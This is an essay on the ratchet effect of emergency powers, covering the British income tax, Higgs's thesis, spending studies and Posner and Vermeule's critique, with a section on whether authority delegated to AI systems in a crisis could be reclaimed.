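# The ratchet effect of emergency powers, and whether authority given to AI in a crisis would be reclaimed

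## Emergency delegations and what it means to take them back

Governments take on unusual authority in wars, depressions, terrorist attacks and epidemics. They ration goods, close borders, detain people without trial and raise taxes to levels that earlier governments thought intolerable. The *ratchet effect* is the claim that this authority shrinks after the crisis but remains greater than it would have been without the crisis, so each emergency leaves government somewhat larger or stronger. The name comes from a toothed wheel that turns only one way. The economic historian Robert Higgs developed the best-known version of the thesis, but other scholars dispute that any general ratchet exists. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because governments and firms have begun to hand decisions to AI systems and may hand over more in a crisis.

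In an *emergency delegation*, a body responds to a crisis by giving an official, an agency or an automated system authority over a decision it could otherwise have kept for itself. A parliament does this when it lets a health minister close schools by order during an epidemic. A war does not involve an emergency delegation to a general if he fights it with the same powers he held in peacetime.

The most visible legal form is a declared state of emergency under a constitution. Spain's government, for instance, can declare a state of alarm on its own for fifteen days but needs parliament's consent to extend it. The powers end when the declaration lapses. A legislature can instead pass a special statute for a particular crisis, which lasts until its end date or until somebody repeals it. It can also pass a standing statute in advance, which confers no extra power until an official declares that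 the danger has arrived. Ending the declaration ends those powers but leaves the statute in place for the next emergency. Old public health laws often work in a similar way. Cyprus, for example, used a quarantine law from 1932 to respond to Covid-19 in 2020.

Emergency spending is a form of delegation, because a vote of money lets a ministry decide who receives it, and the loans that fund it remain after the ministry's discretion ends. In a House of Commons debate in March 1816, recorded in Hansard as *Petitions Against the Property Tax*, the Chancellor of the Exchequer said Britain had borrowed £165 million in the four years before 1816. His main argument for keeping a war tax in peacetime was the strain on the government's credit.

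### Baselines and kinds of survival

*Rollback* is the withdrawal of crisis authority after the crisis. It can be partial, full, or go past the starting point, as when a legislature reacts to wartime abuses by leaving the executive with less power than it had before. Telling these apart requires a *baseline*, the level of authority to compare against, and there are two candidates.

Suppose a government spends 100 a year before a war, and its spending has been growing by 2 per cent a year. Ten years later, with the war over, it spends 115. That is 15 above the pre-war level, but about 7 below the 122 it would have reached on its pre-war trend. If spending had instead been falling before the war and then returned to its pre-war level afterwards, a comparison with that level would show full rollback, while a comparison with the trend would show a ratchet.

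The ratchet thesis is a claim about the trend, which nobody can observe. Analysts have to estimate it from the years before the crisis, and the estimate depends on which years they choose. The level before the crisis is easy to look up, but comparing against it counts ordinary growth as a lasting effect of the emergency.

A power can also survive in several ways. Officials may keep using it under the original emergency grant. The legislature may copy it into ordinary law, so that using it no longer requires an emergency. Or it may become a *dormant power*, which nobody uses but which remains in law, so an official can revive it without a new grant. Ending a dormant power takes a deliberate act, which can need more votes than the grant did. In the United States, for example, Congress can grant a power by simple majority but needs a larger majority to take it back over a president's veto.

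In the faintest kind of survival, an emergency power outlasts the law that granted it. Officials remember how to use it, politicians can point to the time when it worked, and the public half expects it in the next crisis. A count of statutes in force misses this kind of survival, and a count of powers in active use also misses powers that are still law but dormant.

### The British income tax, 1799 to the present

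Before the 1790s Britain paid for its wars with indirect taxes and loans, but the war with revolutionary France, which began in 1793, cost more than these could raise. The prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, spent six years trying to avoid a general income tax, chiefly by raising the rates of existing taxes (Cousins, 2018, *The Failure of the First Income Tax*). In 1799 he introduced one, which took 10 per cent of annual incomes above £200, a graduated share of those between £60 and £200, and nothing below that (UK Parliament, *War and the coming of income tax*).

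Parliament had given the state power to demand information as well as money, and much of the opposition was to the demand for information. London's common council, which spoke for the city's merchants, resolved in December 1798 that the bill would create "an inquisitorial power unknown in this country". Pitt's most important concession, in Cousins's account, was a "secret procedure" that let commercial taxpayers hide their declarations from everyone except special commissioners, who had little power to challenge the figures. The tax collected 27 per cent of the revenue Pitt had predicted from commercial income and 81 per cent of what he had predicted from other income.

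Those figures illustrate the difference between formal and effective authority, which matters later for AI. The commissioners had formal authority to settle a merchant's tax. *Effective authority* belongs to whoever settles a decision in practice, whatever the rules say, and here much of it lay with the merchant. The size of the gap depends on Pitt's forecast having been roughly right. Cousins considers whether Pitt simply miscalculated, but rejects this as the main explanation.

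The first withdrawal came in 1802, when Pitt's successor, Henry Addington, gave up the income tax at the Peace of Amiens. By then the tax was security for £56 million of loans, as Nicholas Vansittart, the Chancellor in 1816, reminded the Commons in a debate recorded in Hansard. To release it, Addington had to impose permanent taxes worth no less than £5 million a year, so a good part of the extra taxation stayed in other forms. War resumed in 1803 and Addington brought the income tax back at 5 per cent. By 1806 the rate was 10 per cent again.

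The Act of 1806 contained what is now called a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The duties were to run until the April after a definitive peace treaty, "and no longer". They expired on 5 April 1815. But Napoleon had returned from exile a few weeks earlier, and that April the Chancellor presented a bill to "revive and continue" the duties (Hansard, *Property tax bill*).

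After Waterloo the government wanted to keep the tax at half its wartime rate until it had paid the remaining costs of the war. The national debt had passed £700 million. According to UK Parliament's *Income tax abolished and reintroduced*, the Commons received almost 400 petitions against the tax. Many of them accused ministers of breaking a promise. Vansittart denied that anyone had made one. He told the House that Pitt had planned from the start to continue the tax for one year of peace for every year of war, and that no parliament could bind itself never to reconsider a measure. An opponent replied by reading the clause of 1806 aloud. The clause could not stop Parliament from voting a new tax, but it meant ministers had to ask for one, and on 18 March 1816 the House refused by 238 votes to 201.

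The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, had expected to win the vote on the tax by about 40, according to Law & Liberty's essay *Reforming a Fiscal Revolution*. He responded to the defeat by cutting the army, the navy and the civil administration, and over the following years he dismantled much of the system of patronage and contracts that Britain had relied on in its eighteenth-century wars.

Twenty-six years later Robert Peel, as prime minister, brought the income tax back in peacetime because he faced a deficit of about £2.6 million and wanted to reduce tariffs. Hansard records that he proposed a charge of 7 pence in the pound, just under 3 per cent, on incomes of £150 or more, "for a time to be limited" and initially for three years. The power to levy the tax had not lain dormant, since Peel needed a new Act, but he reused the five schedules into which the wartime tax had divided income.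 He also started from the returns of 1814, when the tax had fallen on £170 million of income, and adjusted them item by item to estimate a yield of £3.77 million. He may have been personally attached to the idea, since the division list of 1816 includes a "Peel, rt. hon. R.", apparently the same man, among those who voted to keep the tax.

Ireland offers a rough comparison. It had never paid the income tax during the war, and Peel left it out in 1842, partly because the machinery of collection was "complete" in Britain and missing in Ireland. He proposed to raise about £410,000 there from spirits and stamp duties instead. The contrast suggests that a crisis power is more likely to return where the crisis left an apparatus behind, but it is only limited evidence, because not all of the British machinery came from the war. Peel pointed out that Ireland also lacked Britain's assessed taxes,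 which were older than the income tax.

The tax continued beyond its three-year term. In 1848 the Commons was still considering a resolution to extend it "for a limited period", according to Hansard. The Crimean War of 1853 to 1856 raised spending and made abolition less likely, and Britain has had an income tax ever since. The tax is still formally temporary. Under Part 2 of the Income Tax Act 2007, it is due for a year "only if an Act so provides". Parliament now passes such an Act routinely every year, although a renewal requirement ended the tax in 1816.

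An observer in 1830 who asked whether the wartime tax was still in force would have recorded a full rollback, made against the wishes of the government of the day. An observer in 1860 who used the pre-crisis baseline would have recorded a ratchet, because Britain had no income tax before the war with France and now had one in peacetime. The trend baseline gives no clear answer, because Peel's reasons for the tax belonged to the 1840s. Business opinion had swung towards free trade, and the revenue let him remove duties on more than 700 articles, as UK Parliament notes. A government with those aims might well have invented an income tax without the wartime precedent. Doing so would have taken longer without the schedules and returns of 1814 or the argument that the country had paid such a tax before, but how much longer is guesswork.

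### Degrees of delegation to an AI system

Authority given to an AI system also comes in degrees. A health ministry might, for example, use such a system to distribute ventilators among hospitals during an epidemic. At the lowest degree, the system only advises. It produces a list each morning, and no ventilator moves until an official orders it. At a higher degree, the system acts unless a person objects. The lorries leave at noon if nobody has stopped them, so an official who is ill or busy has in effect consented. At the highest degree, the system dispatches the lorries without review, and the ministry learns where they went from a log.

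The ministry's rules might keep delegation at the lowest degree throughout while the degree in practice rises. If the official has 400 recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. She still signs every order, so formal authority has not moved, but it is hard to establish whether effective authority has. A high rate of agreement does not prove it, because a careful reviewer will also agree most of the time with a system that is usually right. How often she notices a bad recommendation would be more informative, as would whether she could draw up the list herself if the system were off for a week. The commissioners of 1799 were in a similar position, because they had no good means of checking a merchant's declaration.

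Rollback in the case of AI therefore means reducing the system's formal authority and also its effective authority. The ministry can reduce the formal authority in an afternoon by changing a rule or a software setting. But if the staff who used to allocate ventilators have left, the official will still sign whatever the system produces, and the system will keep its effective authority. The other conditions also have equivalents for AI. A ministry may write the arrangement into its standing procedures after the epidemic, or it may stop using the system but leave its access to the dispatch software intact, which is a dormant power. Even if the ministry removes the system altogether, hospitals may expect it to return in the next epidemic.

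Delegating authority to an AI system is not in itself a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, points out that people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. It counts a loss of human influence as permanent only when realistic means of restoring it have gone. This is a conceptual argument about extreme outcomes, and it offers no evidence on how often such means survive an emergency. But it does identify what a government would need to keep, beyond a legal right to revoke the grant, to be able to take authority back.

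The first question is whether the powers that governments take in a crisis persist after it, and against which baseline to measure this. The second is whether authority given to AI systems in an emergency would be harder to withdraw than those powers, easier, or about the same.

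## The case that crises leave government permanently larger

Robert Higgs set out the ratchet thesis in *Crisis and Leviathan* (Higgs, 2012), a history of the United States government first published in 1987. By the usual measures, such as federal spending as a share of national output, the government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900. Higgs accepts that it would have grown anyway because of slow social changes and the demands of organised groups. But he argues that the two world wars and the Great Depression left it larger than it would otherwise have been, and that the authority it gained over economic life matters more than the growth in its spending.

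### The five phases

Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, divides a crisis into five phases. Government grows slowly in normal times, then expands rapidly when the crisis begins. In the third phase, maturity, officials run and adjust the emergency programmes. Retrenchment follows once the danger has passed, and then a new normality. Higgs defines the size of government as a composite of how much it does, how many areas of life it covers and how much power it has in them.

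Nobody has compiled such an index, so the figures below are imaginary. The index starts at 100 in year 0 and grows by 2 per cent a year in normal times.

| Point in the episode | Year | Size of government | Size on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis begins | 10 | 122 | 122 |
| Expansion ends | 12 | 180 | 127 |
| Maturity ends | 15 | 180 | 135 |
| Retrenchment ends | 17 | 150 | 140 |
| Ten years into the new normality | 27 | 183 | 171 |

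When retrenchment ends, government is 28 points larger than when the crisis began. Ordinary growth would have added 18 of those points, so the ratchet effect accounts for the other 10.

Whether the increase is permanent depends on how fast government grows after the crisis. In the table, growth resumes at its old rate, so government remains about 7 per cent above the old trend indefinitely. If it grew by 1.3 per cent a year instead of 2, it would return to the old trend after another ten years, and the effect of the crisis would be long but temporary. Higgs also has a stronger version of the thesis, in which crises raise the growth rate in the normal years that follow, so the gap widens.

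### How a crisis adds powers

Higgs first explains why so little changes in ordinary times. Almost every important proposal has organised opponents who are usually strong enough to block or weaken it. Government departments and lobbies therefore accumulate plans they cannot get adopted, and promote them during quiet years so that the public will find them familiar when an opportunity comes.

In a crisis, frightened people want the government to "do something". Few of them have a definite idea of what it should do, so they leave the choice to officials, who turn to plans that already exist. Higgs describes the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as mostly a collection of provisions that the Department of Justice had long wanted. He says much the same of the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 and the farm lobby. Officials and lobbies also improvise, as in 1933, when they proposed to raise the price of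 farm exports by devaluing the dollar.

Vote-trading then removes the opposition. Suppose a legislature has three blocs of 33 members, representing farmers, banks and unions, and each bloc wants a bill the other two dislike. Normally each bill fails by 66 votes to 33. In a crisis the blocs can agree to drop their objections to one another's bills, and all three pass. The public also makes this bargain easier, because it sees a long list of new laws as a vigorous response.

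A government could fight a war by raising taxes, hiring soldiers and buying steel at the market price. Higgs argues that governments take new authority instead because taxes make the cost of a policy obvious, while commands hide much of it. When the United States introduced conscription in 1917, Higgs notes, it avoided paying soldiers a market wage. The conscripts bore the difference, which did not appear in any budget. Price controls and compulsory orders to suppliers hide costs in a similar way.

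### Why some of the powers stay

Many emergency measures end after the crisis, as people expect. Others have acquired a *constituency*, meaning the people and organisations that gain from a programme and work to keep it. Higgs argues that people fight harder to keep a benefit than they would to obtain it. An agency that has lost its original task can also look for a new one. The War Finance Corporation steered capital to American war industries during the First World War, and after the armistice its managing director turned it to financing farm exports to Europe.

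Higgs ranks the gains from a crisis by their value to those who want to keep them. From least to most valuable, they are new appointments, policies, agencies, statutes and court decisions. Congress finds it easier to pass a statute than to repeal one because its procedures favour defenders of existing law. Court decisions rank highest because judges use them as precedents in normal times. In 1917, for example, the Supreme Court upheld by five votes to four a law that raised railway wages to avert a national strike. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes relied on that decision in 1934, when the Court allowed Minnesota to delay mortgage foreclosures. He wrote that an emergency does not create power but "may furnish the occasion for the exercise of power".

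Higgs gives the most weight to changes in belief. People who come through a crisis under an active government tend to credit the government with the result and trust it with more the next time. They also get used to impositions. Higgs recalls that the young men he knew in the 1950s regarded conscription much as they regarded the risk of a road accident. He adds that this began to change with the Vietnam War. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, so the example also shows that people can stop accepting a crisis power they had grown used to.

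Higgs, a critic of big government, calls the people who exploit crises opportunists. But a programme can also last because voters tried it in an emergency and found it useful, as may have happened with federal deposit insurance, which dates from the banking crisis of 1933. Higgs's index would rise by the same amount whether lobbyists had preserved a programme or voters had come to value it, so evidence of a ratchet is not evidence that the surviving measures do harm.

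### The ideological condition

Higgs thinks a crisis enlarges government only where the dominant ideology already leads people to look to the state for rescue. His main evidence is the American depression of 1893 to 1896, which he calls a crisis without a ratchet. Unemployment reached 18 per cent, and unemployed men marched towards Washington to demand relief. President Grover Cleveland refused it because he believed that relief was a matter for local government and private charity. He also kept the dollar on the gold standard and resisted pressure to endorse an income tax. In the Progressive Era that followed, many intellectuals and business leaders came round to federal intervention, and Higgs believes this is why later crises did enlarge government.

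The comparison is suggestive, but more than ideology had changed by 1933. The federal government had acquired an income tax and a central bank in 1913, so Roosevelt had tools that Cleveland had lacked. Higgs treats both as products of the new ideology, but they could equally support an explanation based on administrative capacity. So could Peel's decision in 1842 to reintroduce the income tax in Britain but not in Ireland, which lacked the machinery to collect it.

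Older history also suggests that war can build up a state without any progressive ideology. According to *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a survey of quantitative research, frequent wars and costly gunpowder weapons forced the states of early modern Europe to create fiscal systems and find new revenue. Higgs limits his claim to the United States since the Progressive Era, so this does not contradict him directly, but it suggests that his condition applies better to economic controls than to taxes.

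### From the War Industries Board to the National Recovery Administration

The War Industries Board of 1917 and 1918 shows how a crisis power can have effects long after it ends. The board decided which industries would get scarce materials first, allocated those materials and fixed some prices. Both critics and admirers spoke of "war socialism". The Wilson administration closed the board soon after the armistice, and by 1925 no trace of it remained among federal agencies.

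Roosevelt's administration returned to the model in 1933. The National Industrial Recovery Act let each industry draw up a code covering wages, hours and trade practices, which the president could give legal force. A new agency, the National Recovery Administration, supervised the codes. Its head, General Hugh Johnson, had represented the army on the War Industries Board. Raymond Moley, one of Roosevelt's advisers, saw the same "war psychology" among officials in 1933 as in 1917. Higgs notes that the government denounced uncooperative businesses as "slackers".

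The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 1935, but workers' right to organise and bargain collectively survived. The War Labor Board, another wartime agency, had recognised that right in 1918, and the Recovery Act had required every code to include it. Congress put it into permanent law in the National Labor Relations Act of 1935.

This is good evidence that officials remembered the wartime arrangements and copied them, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without the war. In 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, and the government might have organised industry into cartels even without a wartime precedent. The executive also rolled back these powers in 1918, and the courts did so again in 1935. Higgs can reply that the second rollback was necessary only because the first had left the idea intact.

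### The displacement effect

Higgs had predecessors in public finance. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, described a "displacement effect" in British spending from 1890 onwards. They supposed that in settled times, citizens' idea of a tolerable tax burden limits the government, so it can spend more only as incomes grow. In a major war, people accept taxes they would have refused before. By the time the war ends they are used to the new burden, so spending does not have to fall all the way back.

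Suppose people will tolerate taxes of 10 per cent of national income before a war and 30 per cent during it. Afterwards they expect some relief but will still put up with 20 per cent. If defence and debt interest now take 5 percentage points more than before the war, the government has another 5 points for things it could not afford before, such as pensions or housing. Civilian spending has replaced war spending, and total spending remains at twice its prewar share of national income.

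Peacock and Wiseman explain how much government spends, and their mechanism works through taxpayers. Higgs mainly explains what government has authority to do, and his mechanism works through officials, legislators and interest groups. But in both accounts, a crisis changes what the public will accept.

The British income tax fits poorly with Peacock and Wiseman's account, since in 1816 the Commons refused to keep it in peacetime even at half the wartime rate. The evidence from the twentieth century is also mixed. According to Perlego's *Public Expenditure*, which draws on work by the economist Richard Musgrave, the effect seems to have operated only briefly in Britain and West Germany after the world wars, and less strongly in the United States.

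### Tests on spending data

The broadest early test came from Rasler and Thompson (1985), in *War Making and State Making*. They used spending and tax series for Britain from 1700, the United States from 1792, France from 1815 and Japan from 1878, all ending in 1979 or 1980. To each they applied a Box-Tiao intervention model, a method for measuring whether an event shifted a series. In its simplest form the model is

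y(t) = ω·I(t) + N(t)

Here y(t) is spending in year t, and N(t) combines the part that follows from the series' past behaviour with random variation. I(t) is 0 before the war and 1 from its outbreak onwards, and ω is the size of the jump in spending. To model a temporary effect, the analyst replaces this lasting step with an effect that fades after the war.

Rasler and Thompson found that global wars, the most intense and extensive conflicts, tended to cause abrupt and permanent increases in government spending, while most other wars between states caused temporary ones. Civilian spending rose as well as military spending, so the cost of armies does not fully explain the increases. Some of the increases came before 1900, which again suggests that they do not depend on a progressive ideology. Although the result supports a ratchet effect for a handful of enormous wars, it counts against one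 for wars in general.

A lasting increase in spending that begins around the time of a war can still have another cause. Britain, for example, extended the vote to most adults in 1918. If the wider franchise raised spending, that increase would begin at about the same time as any caused by the war, and the model would count both as effects of the war.

In *Persistence in Government Spending Fluctuations*, Goff (1998) measured how much of an unexpected rise in spending remains in later years, without singling out particular wars. He used two methods. In the first, he fitted a model that predicts spending from past spending and traced the effect of a single shock over time. The second, which the economist John Cochrane devised, compares changes over long and short periods. The variance of ten-year changes would be about ten times that of one-year changes if every shock were permanent, and much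 less than ten times if shocks faded. Goff found strong persistence with both methods and concluded that Peacock and Wiseman had been right.

But persistence alone does not establish a ratchet. If sudden cuts in spending last as long as sudden increases, government grows or shrinks with events and has no special tendency to grow. Under the ratchet thesis, crises enlarge government and nothing afterwards shrinks it by as much. Goff's result fits that thesis, but it also fits a tendency for spending to stay at whatever level it has reached.

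Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined American federal spending since 1800. He first found four apparent ratchets, at the Civil War, the two world wars and the Great Depression. He then accounted for war-related spending and for serial correlation, the tendency of one year's figure to resemble the last, which means that twenty high years in a row are not twenty separate pieces of evidence. After these corrections, only the First World War and the Depression still stood out clearly, and both fell close to a large change in the underlying growth rate early in the twentieth century. Holcombe concluded that the real puzzle was why government grew so much faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

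Holcombe (1997), in *Federal Government Growth Before the New Deal*, places the beginning of modern growth in the Progressive Era, before the United States entered the First World War. If he is right, the war cannot have started the acceleration. Higgs could accept this, since he also thinks the ideological change came first, and still argue that the crises kept growth going. The data cannot easily settle the matter, because the new ideology, a world war and a depression all arrived within about forty years, and this happened only once. Economists also disagree about the date. Tullock, in *Government Spending*, treats the whole period from 1790 to 1929 as level and concludes that economists "do not really know why" governments grew afterwards.

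Henrekson reassessed displacement in *The Peacock and Wiseman displacement effect* (1990). Durevall and Henrekson (2011), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long–Run Government Expenditure*, later tested the ratchet against its main rival, Wagner's law, which holds that government takes a growing share of income as a country becomes richer. They applied cointegration analysis to Swedish and British data that begin in the early nineteenth century. This method tests whether two series, such as spending and national income, keep a stable long-run relationship even though each drifts.

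In this framework, a ratchet means that government spending returns to its long-run relationship with income more slowly when it is too high than when it is too low. Durevall and Henrekson found some evidence of this in Britain, especially after the Second World War, but concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of the growth of government. They also found limited support for Wagner's law, the idea that government's share of the economy rises with income. The law did not hold before 1860, and in recent periods it held only after they allowed for the age of the population.

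These studies disagree partly because their definitions differ. If spending rose from 10 to 15 per cent of national income during a war and then stayed there, Rasler and Thompson would record a permanent effect and Goff a persistent shock. Holcombe would ask whether growth had already sped up before the war, in which case the new trend might explain the whole increase. Durevall and Henrekson would need to see how spending behaves when it has to fall, which a single rise doesn't show.

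The choice of countries and periods also matters. Rasler and Thompson studied four powers that fought in the largest wars in history, while Sweden stayed out of both world wars. Together, the results make it likely that the very largest crises left some governments spending more than they otherwise would have, but they do not support the claim that crises in general have this effect. Much of the recent work in Higgs's tradition has applied his model to new cases, such as American nuclear weapons and the rivalry between the United States and China, so the evidence on spending has changed little since 2011.

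### Whether the thesis can be refuted

Higgs thinks none of these tests addresses his main claim. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he complains that economists treat the thesis as being only about spending, when it also concerns the scope and power of government, for which there is no convenient data series. As an example, he cites a passage from Godfrey Hodgson's biography of Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. Hodgson wrote that wartime service gave a generation of ambitious Americans "a taste for power" and an orientation towards government that they kept when they returned to their law firms and universities. Many of them went on to run American foreign policy in the Cold War. Higgs regards this as a legacy of the emergency that budget figures cannot show.

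He is right that spending can be a poor guide to authority, and sometimes spending falls as authority grows. Suppose a government needs a million soldiers and would have to pay volunteers $50,000 each a year. If it conscripts them and pays $20,000, it spends $30 billion less a year but has more power over its citizens. Holcombe concedes a related point about his own field, that the idea of minimal government growth in the nineteenth century becomes doubtful once regulation counts as part of government.

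This reply, though, makes it hard to think of a history that would count against the general thesis. If spending returns to its old trend, a defender can say that legal powers did not. If the powers have lapsed, there may be a court precedent, and if there is no precedent, people's beliefs may have changed. If a crisis leaves nothing behind, as in the 1890s, the defender can say that the ideology of the time did not favour larger government. The thesis also sets no deadline for a legacy to appear, since Roosevelt's officials revived the War Industries Board's methods more than fourteen years after the board was dissolved. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a stronger objection, denying that any general mechanism of this kind exists.

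More specific claims are easier to test, and Higgs has proposed some. In 1917 Congress gave the president power to control dealings in gold and foreign currency, and in March 1933 Roosevelt used that wartime law to close the banks. Higgs hypothesizes that politicians who had lived through the earlier controls found the gold policy of 1933 and 1934 easier to accept. A historian could look for evidence of this in private papers, committee hearings and floor debates. If nobody involved ever appealed to the wartime experience, the claim about beliefs would be doubtful, although the bank closure would still have relied on the 1917 law.

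A similar approach works for a single emergency law. An investigator can check whether the legislature had rejected the power before the crisis, whether the power was still in force ten years later, and whether officials were by then using it for purposes unrelated to the original danger. To avoid a biased sample, she would have to choose the laws before knowing what became of them, because a list that starts with laws known for lasting will always look like a ratchet.

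## The case that there is no general ratchet

The economists who tested Higgs's thesis mostly argued about how to read the spending figures. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, reject the idea of a legal ratchet, in which each emergency weakens constitutional protections and the executive keeps some of the extra power afterwards.

In their article, Posner and Vermeule defend the *accommodation* view, that courts should let the executive do things in an emergency that they would forbid in normal times. Supporters of the rival *strict enforcement* view want courts to apply the same constitutional rules throughout. They say that deferential judges overlook the risk that emergency powers will outlast the emergency and the risk that panic will produce bad policy. Posner and Vermeule think that neither argument has had rigorous analysis. They object that the concept of a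 ratchet is unclear, that no institution drives the ratchet, that the argument relies on a doubtful psychology of adaptation, and that a ratchet might do no harm.

### What would count as a ratchet

A ratchet has a catch that stops its wheel from turning back. The political metaphor needs an equivalent, but people often use the metaphor without saying what that equivalent is. A writer on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2010) thought policy ratchets were quite common but had not seen a fully satisfactory analysis of the metaphor or the phenomenon.

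If nothing prevents a reversal, a lasting change may only be inertia, as it may be in Goff's spending data. Executive power could even rise on balance with nothing to stop it from falling, if six emergencies out of ten happened to raise it and four to lower it.

A long rise in executive power does not establish a ratchet either. Posner and Vermeule think that changes in technology and population explain such a rise better than repeated emergencies do. A president who governs a national economy and can address every household by television would probably be more powerful than one in 1850, even after a century of peace. They add that individual rights may have grown over the same period, which people worried about the ratchet tend to ignore. This is a good reply to anyone who infers a ratchet from the trend alone, but a weaker one to Higgs, who proposes a mechanism and compares the size of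 government with what it would have been without the crises.

Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. If an attack reveals a danger that will last for thirty years, rational legislators might grant a power for thirty years. Executive authority would then be above both its pre-crisis level and its old trend, but not excessive by Vermeule's standard.

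### Whether anything stops powers from falling

Posner and Vermeule mainly object that the theory has no mechanism that lets executive power rise and then prevents it from falling. They also find its assumptions about rationality implausible. Legislators who expect a power to outlast its emergency can refuse it or give it an end date, as Parliament did with the income tax in 1806. A ratchet therefore requires legislators who repeatedly fail to foresee that powers will persist, or who foresee it and don't mind.

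The constituencies that Higgs describes and an American president's power to veto a repeal are two candidates for the missing mechanism. A third comes from an exchange with Mark Tushnet, a constitutional scholar who published a response to the article. *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004) reports his view that emergencies matter in two ways. They supply information, as when the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that airlines had wrongly assumed that hijackers would not kill themselves and could not fly the aircraft. They also loosen political constraints. After the attacks, officials who cared less about civil liberties than the public did could enact preferences that they could not have enacted before.

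Posner and Vermeule agree that emergencies widen what is politically possible, and they explain the deadlock before an emergency partly by the constant difficulty of changing the status quo. If an emergency suspends that difficulty and it returns once the danger has passed, it will then protect whatever officials enacted in the meantime. This is the kind of mechanism they said was missing, but it would protect a new liberty just as well as a new power, so it produces a ratchet only if emergencies mostly lead to grants of power. Their claim that no mechanism exists is therefore too strong, but this does not refute their doubt that any mechanism generally favours the state.

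Courts can also end a power that a legislature has left in place. *Holmes on Emergencies*, a study of the Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, describes a doctrine it calls "ex post sunsetting". Holmes treated whether an emergency existed, and how long it lasted, as questions of fact. A court that follows him can uphold a measure such as rent control during a housing emergency and end it once the emergency is over, even if the statute has no end date. This only works if somebody brings a case and judges are willing to declare the emergency over.

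### Whether people get used to lost liberties

Higgs's point that people get used to impositions relies on what philosophers call *adaptive preferences*, meaning preferences that change to fit what people can have. A traveller who has gone through airport searches for ten years may no longer want to fly without them, and so would not vote to end them.

The legal scholar Oren Gross argues that emergency measures tend to become normal, and that people then judge the next measure against them. His argument challenges lawyers' usual assumption that normality is the rule, emergency is the exception, and the two can be kept apart. Suppose the police may hold a suspect for two days without charge, and after a bombing the legislature raises the limit to seven. If the limit is still seven after the next bombing, a proposal for fourteen days will look like a doubling, although it is seven times the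 original limit.

The problem is worse when an emergency has no clear end, because there is no later period in which to measure rollback. Tushnet (2003), in *Defending Korematsu?*, compares the "war on terrorism" to the war on crime, a lasting condition that will never end with a peace treaty. He concludes that the normal constitutional rules should apply to the war on terrorism.

But adaptation can work in either direction, because people had also adapted to conditions before the crisis. Posner and Vermeule argue that an emergency can free people from preferences they formed under an unjust status quo, citing the American women who entered industry during the Second World War. If people adapt, they will accept whatever has lasted, which need not mean less liberty. Gross's argument is strongest for measures that stay in force for years. Even then, people can lose the habit of accepting them,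 as Americans did with the draft.

### Whether a lasting change would be bad

Posner and Vermeule also doubt that a ratchet would be bad if it existed. In their reply to Tushnet, they credit the Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves, and the Depression with social security and labour regulation. They note that soldiers have often won the vote by pointing out that the state expected them to fight, and that colonies have often gained independence after helping a colonial power fight a war. In such cases a government needs its people's help and has to offer something in return.

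The list credits the First World War with the American income tax, but the tax dates from 1913, a year before the war began. Some of these reforms might also have come without a crisis, which is the same objection the two authors make to the ratchet.

They also argue that emergency policies are no more likely to be bad than ordinary ones, because politicians are no more cynical in an emergency than at other times. Tushnet's history gives some reason to doubt this. He finds that when American officials restricted liberties in wartime, at least some of them usually knew that the threat was exaggerated or that the measure was unlikely to work. The public could not check because the government held the relevant information. Officials keep such information secret in peacetime too, but a war gives them a better excuse.

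Posner and Vermeule's appeal to good outcomes also concedes something to the other side, because they trace social security, a lasting enlargement of government, to a crisis. If they are right, emergencies do sometimes leave permanent changes, and part of the disagreement is over whether those changes are welcome. Their more modest point, that a power can persist without doing harm, still stands.

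### The libertarian ratchet

In an optimistic version of the thesis, which Posner and Vermeule call the *libertarian ratchet*, rights expand after each emergency and the next emergency does not undo the gain. The legal scholar Pushaw describes it as the idea that wars have produced ever-increasing respect for civil liberties.

American law on subversive speech, as Tushnet describes it, fits this pattern well. From 1919 the Supreme Court let juries convict people whose words had a natural tendency to make listeners break the law. In 1951 it restated the test in terms that seemed to protect speakers better, though it upheld the convictions of the Communist Party's leaders. In 1961 it required prosecutors to show that a member of such a group was active and specifically intended its illegal aims. In 1969, during the protests against the Vietnam War, it limited convictions to speech directed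 to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it.

Posner and Vermeule also reject the libertarian ratchet. They argue that a growth in rights is not a ratchet process either, because a ratchet needs a mechanism that lets rights expand and keeps them from contracting, and that the growth may have causes other than war. When the Court expanded speech rights in the 1960s, for example, it was also expanding the rights of criminal defendants and racial minorities, in disputes that had little to do with foreign enemies. Even if the libertarian ratchet were real, it would not justify abuses along the way. Pushaw insists that a president can never excuse a gratuitous restriction by pointing to improvements that might follow.

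### Learning from earlier excesses

Regret is one possible mechanism for the libertarian ratchet. Stone (2003), in *Civil Liberties in Wartime*, holds that Americans restrict liberties too harshly in a crisis and regret it later. Tushnet argues that the regret accumulates. Each generation knows that earlier governments exaggerated threats, so it allows its own government to do less.

During the Civil War, President Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, and got Congress's approval only afterwards. He also had military courts try civilians in places where the ordinary courts were open. In 1864 the Supreme Court held that it had no jurisdiction to review such a trial. In 1866, after the war, it ruled that the trials were unconstitutional.

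In the Second World War the U.S. government confined more than 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. General John DeWitt, the commander on the West Coast, recommended the policy in February 1942, writing that the absence of any sabotage so far was a "disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage would come. *War Stories* (The American Interest, 2006) reports that after the attacks of 2001 the authorities rounded up fewer than 5,000 people, none of them citizens. That is far fewer, but the threats were different, and the later figure leaves out the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay.

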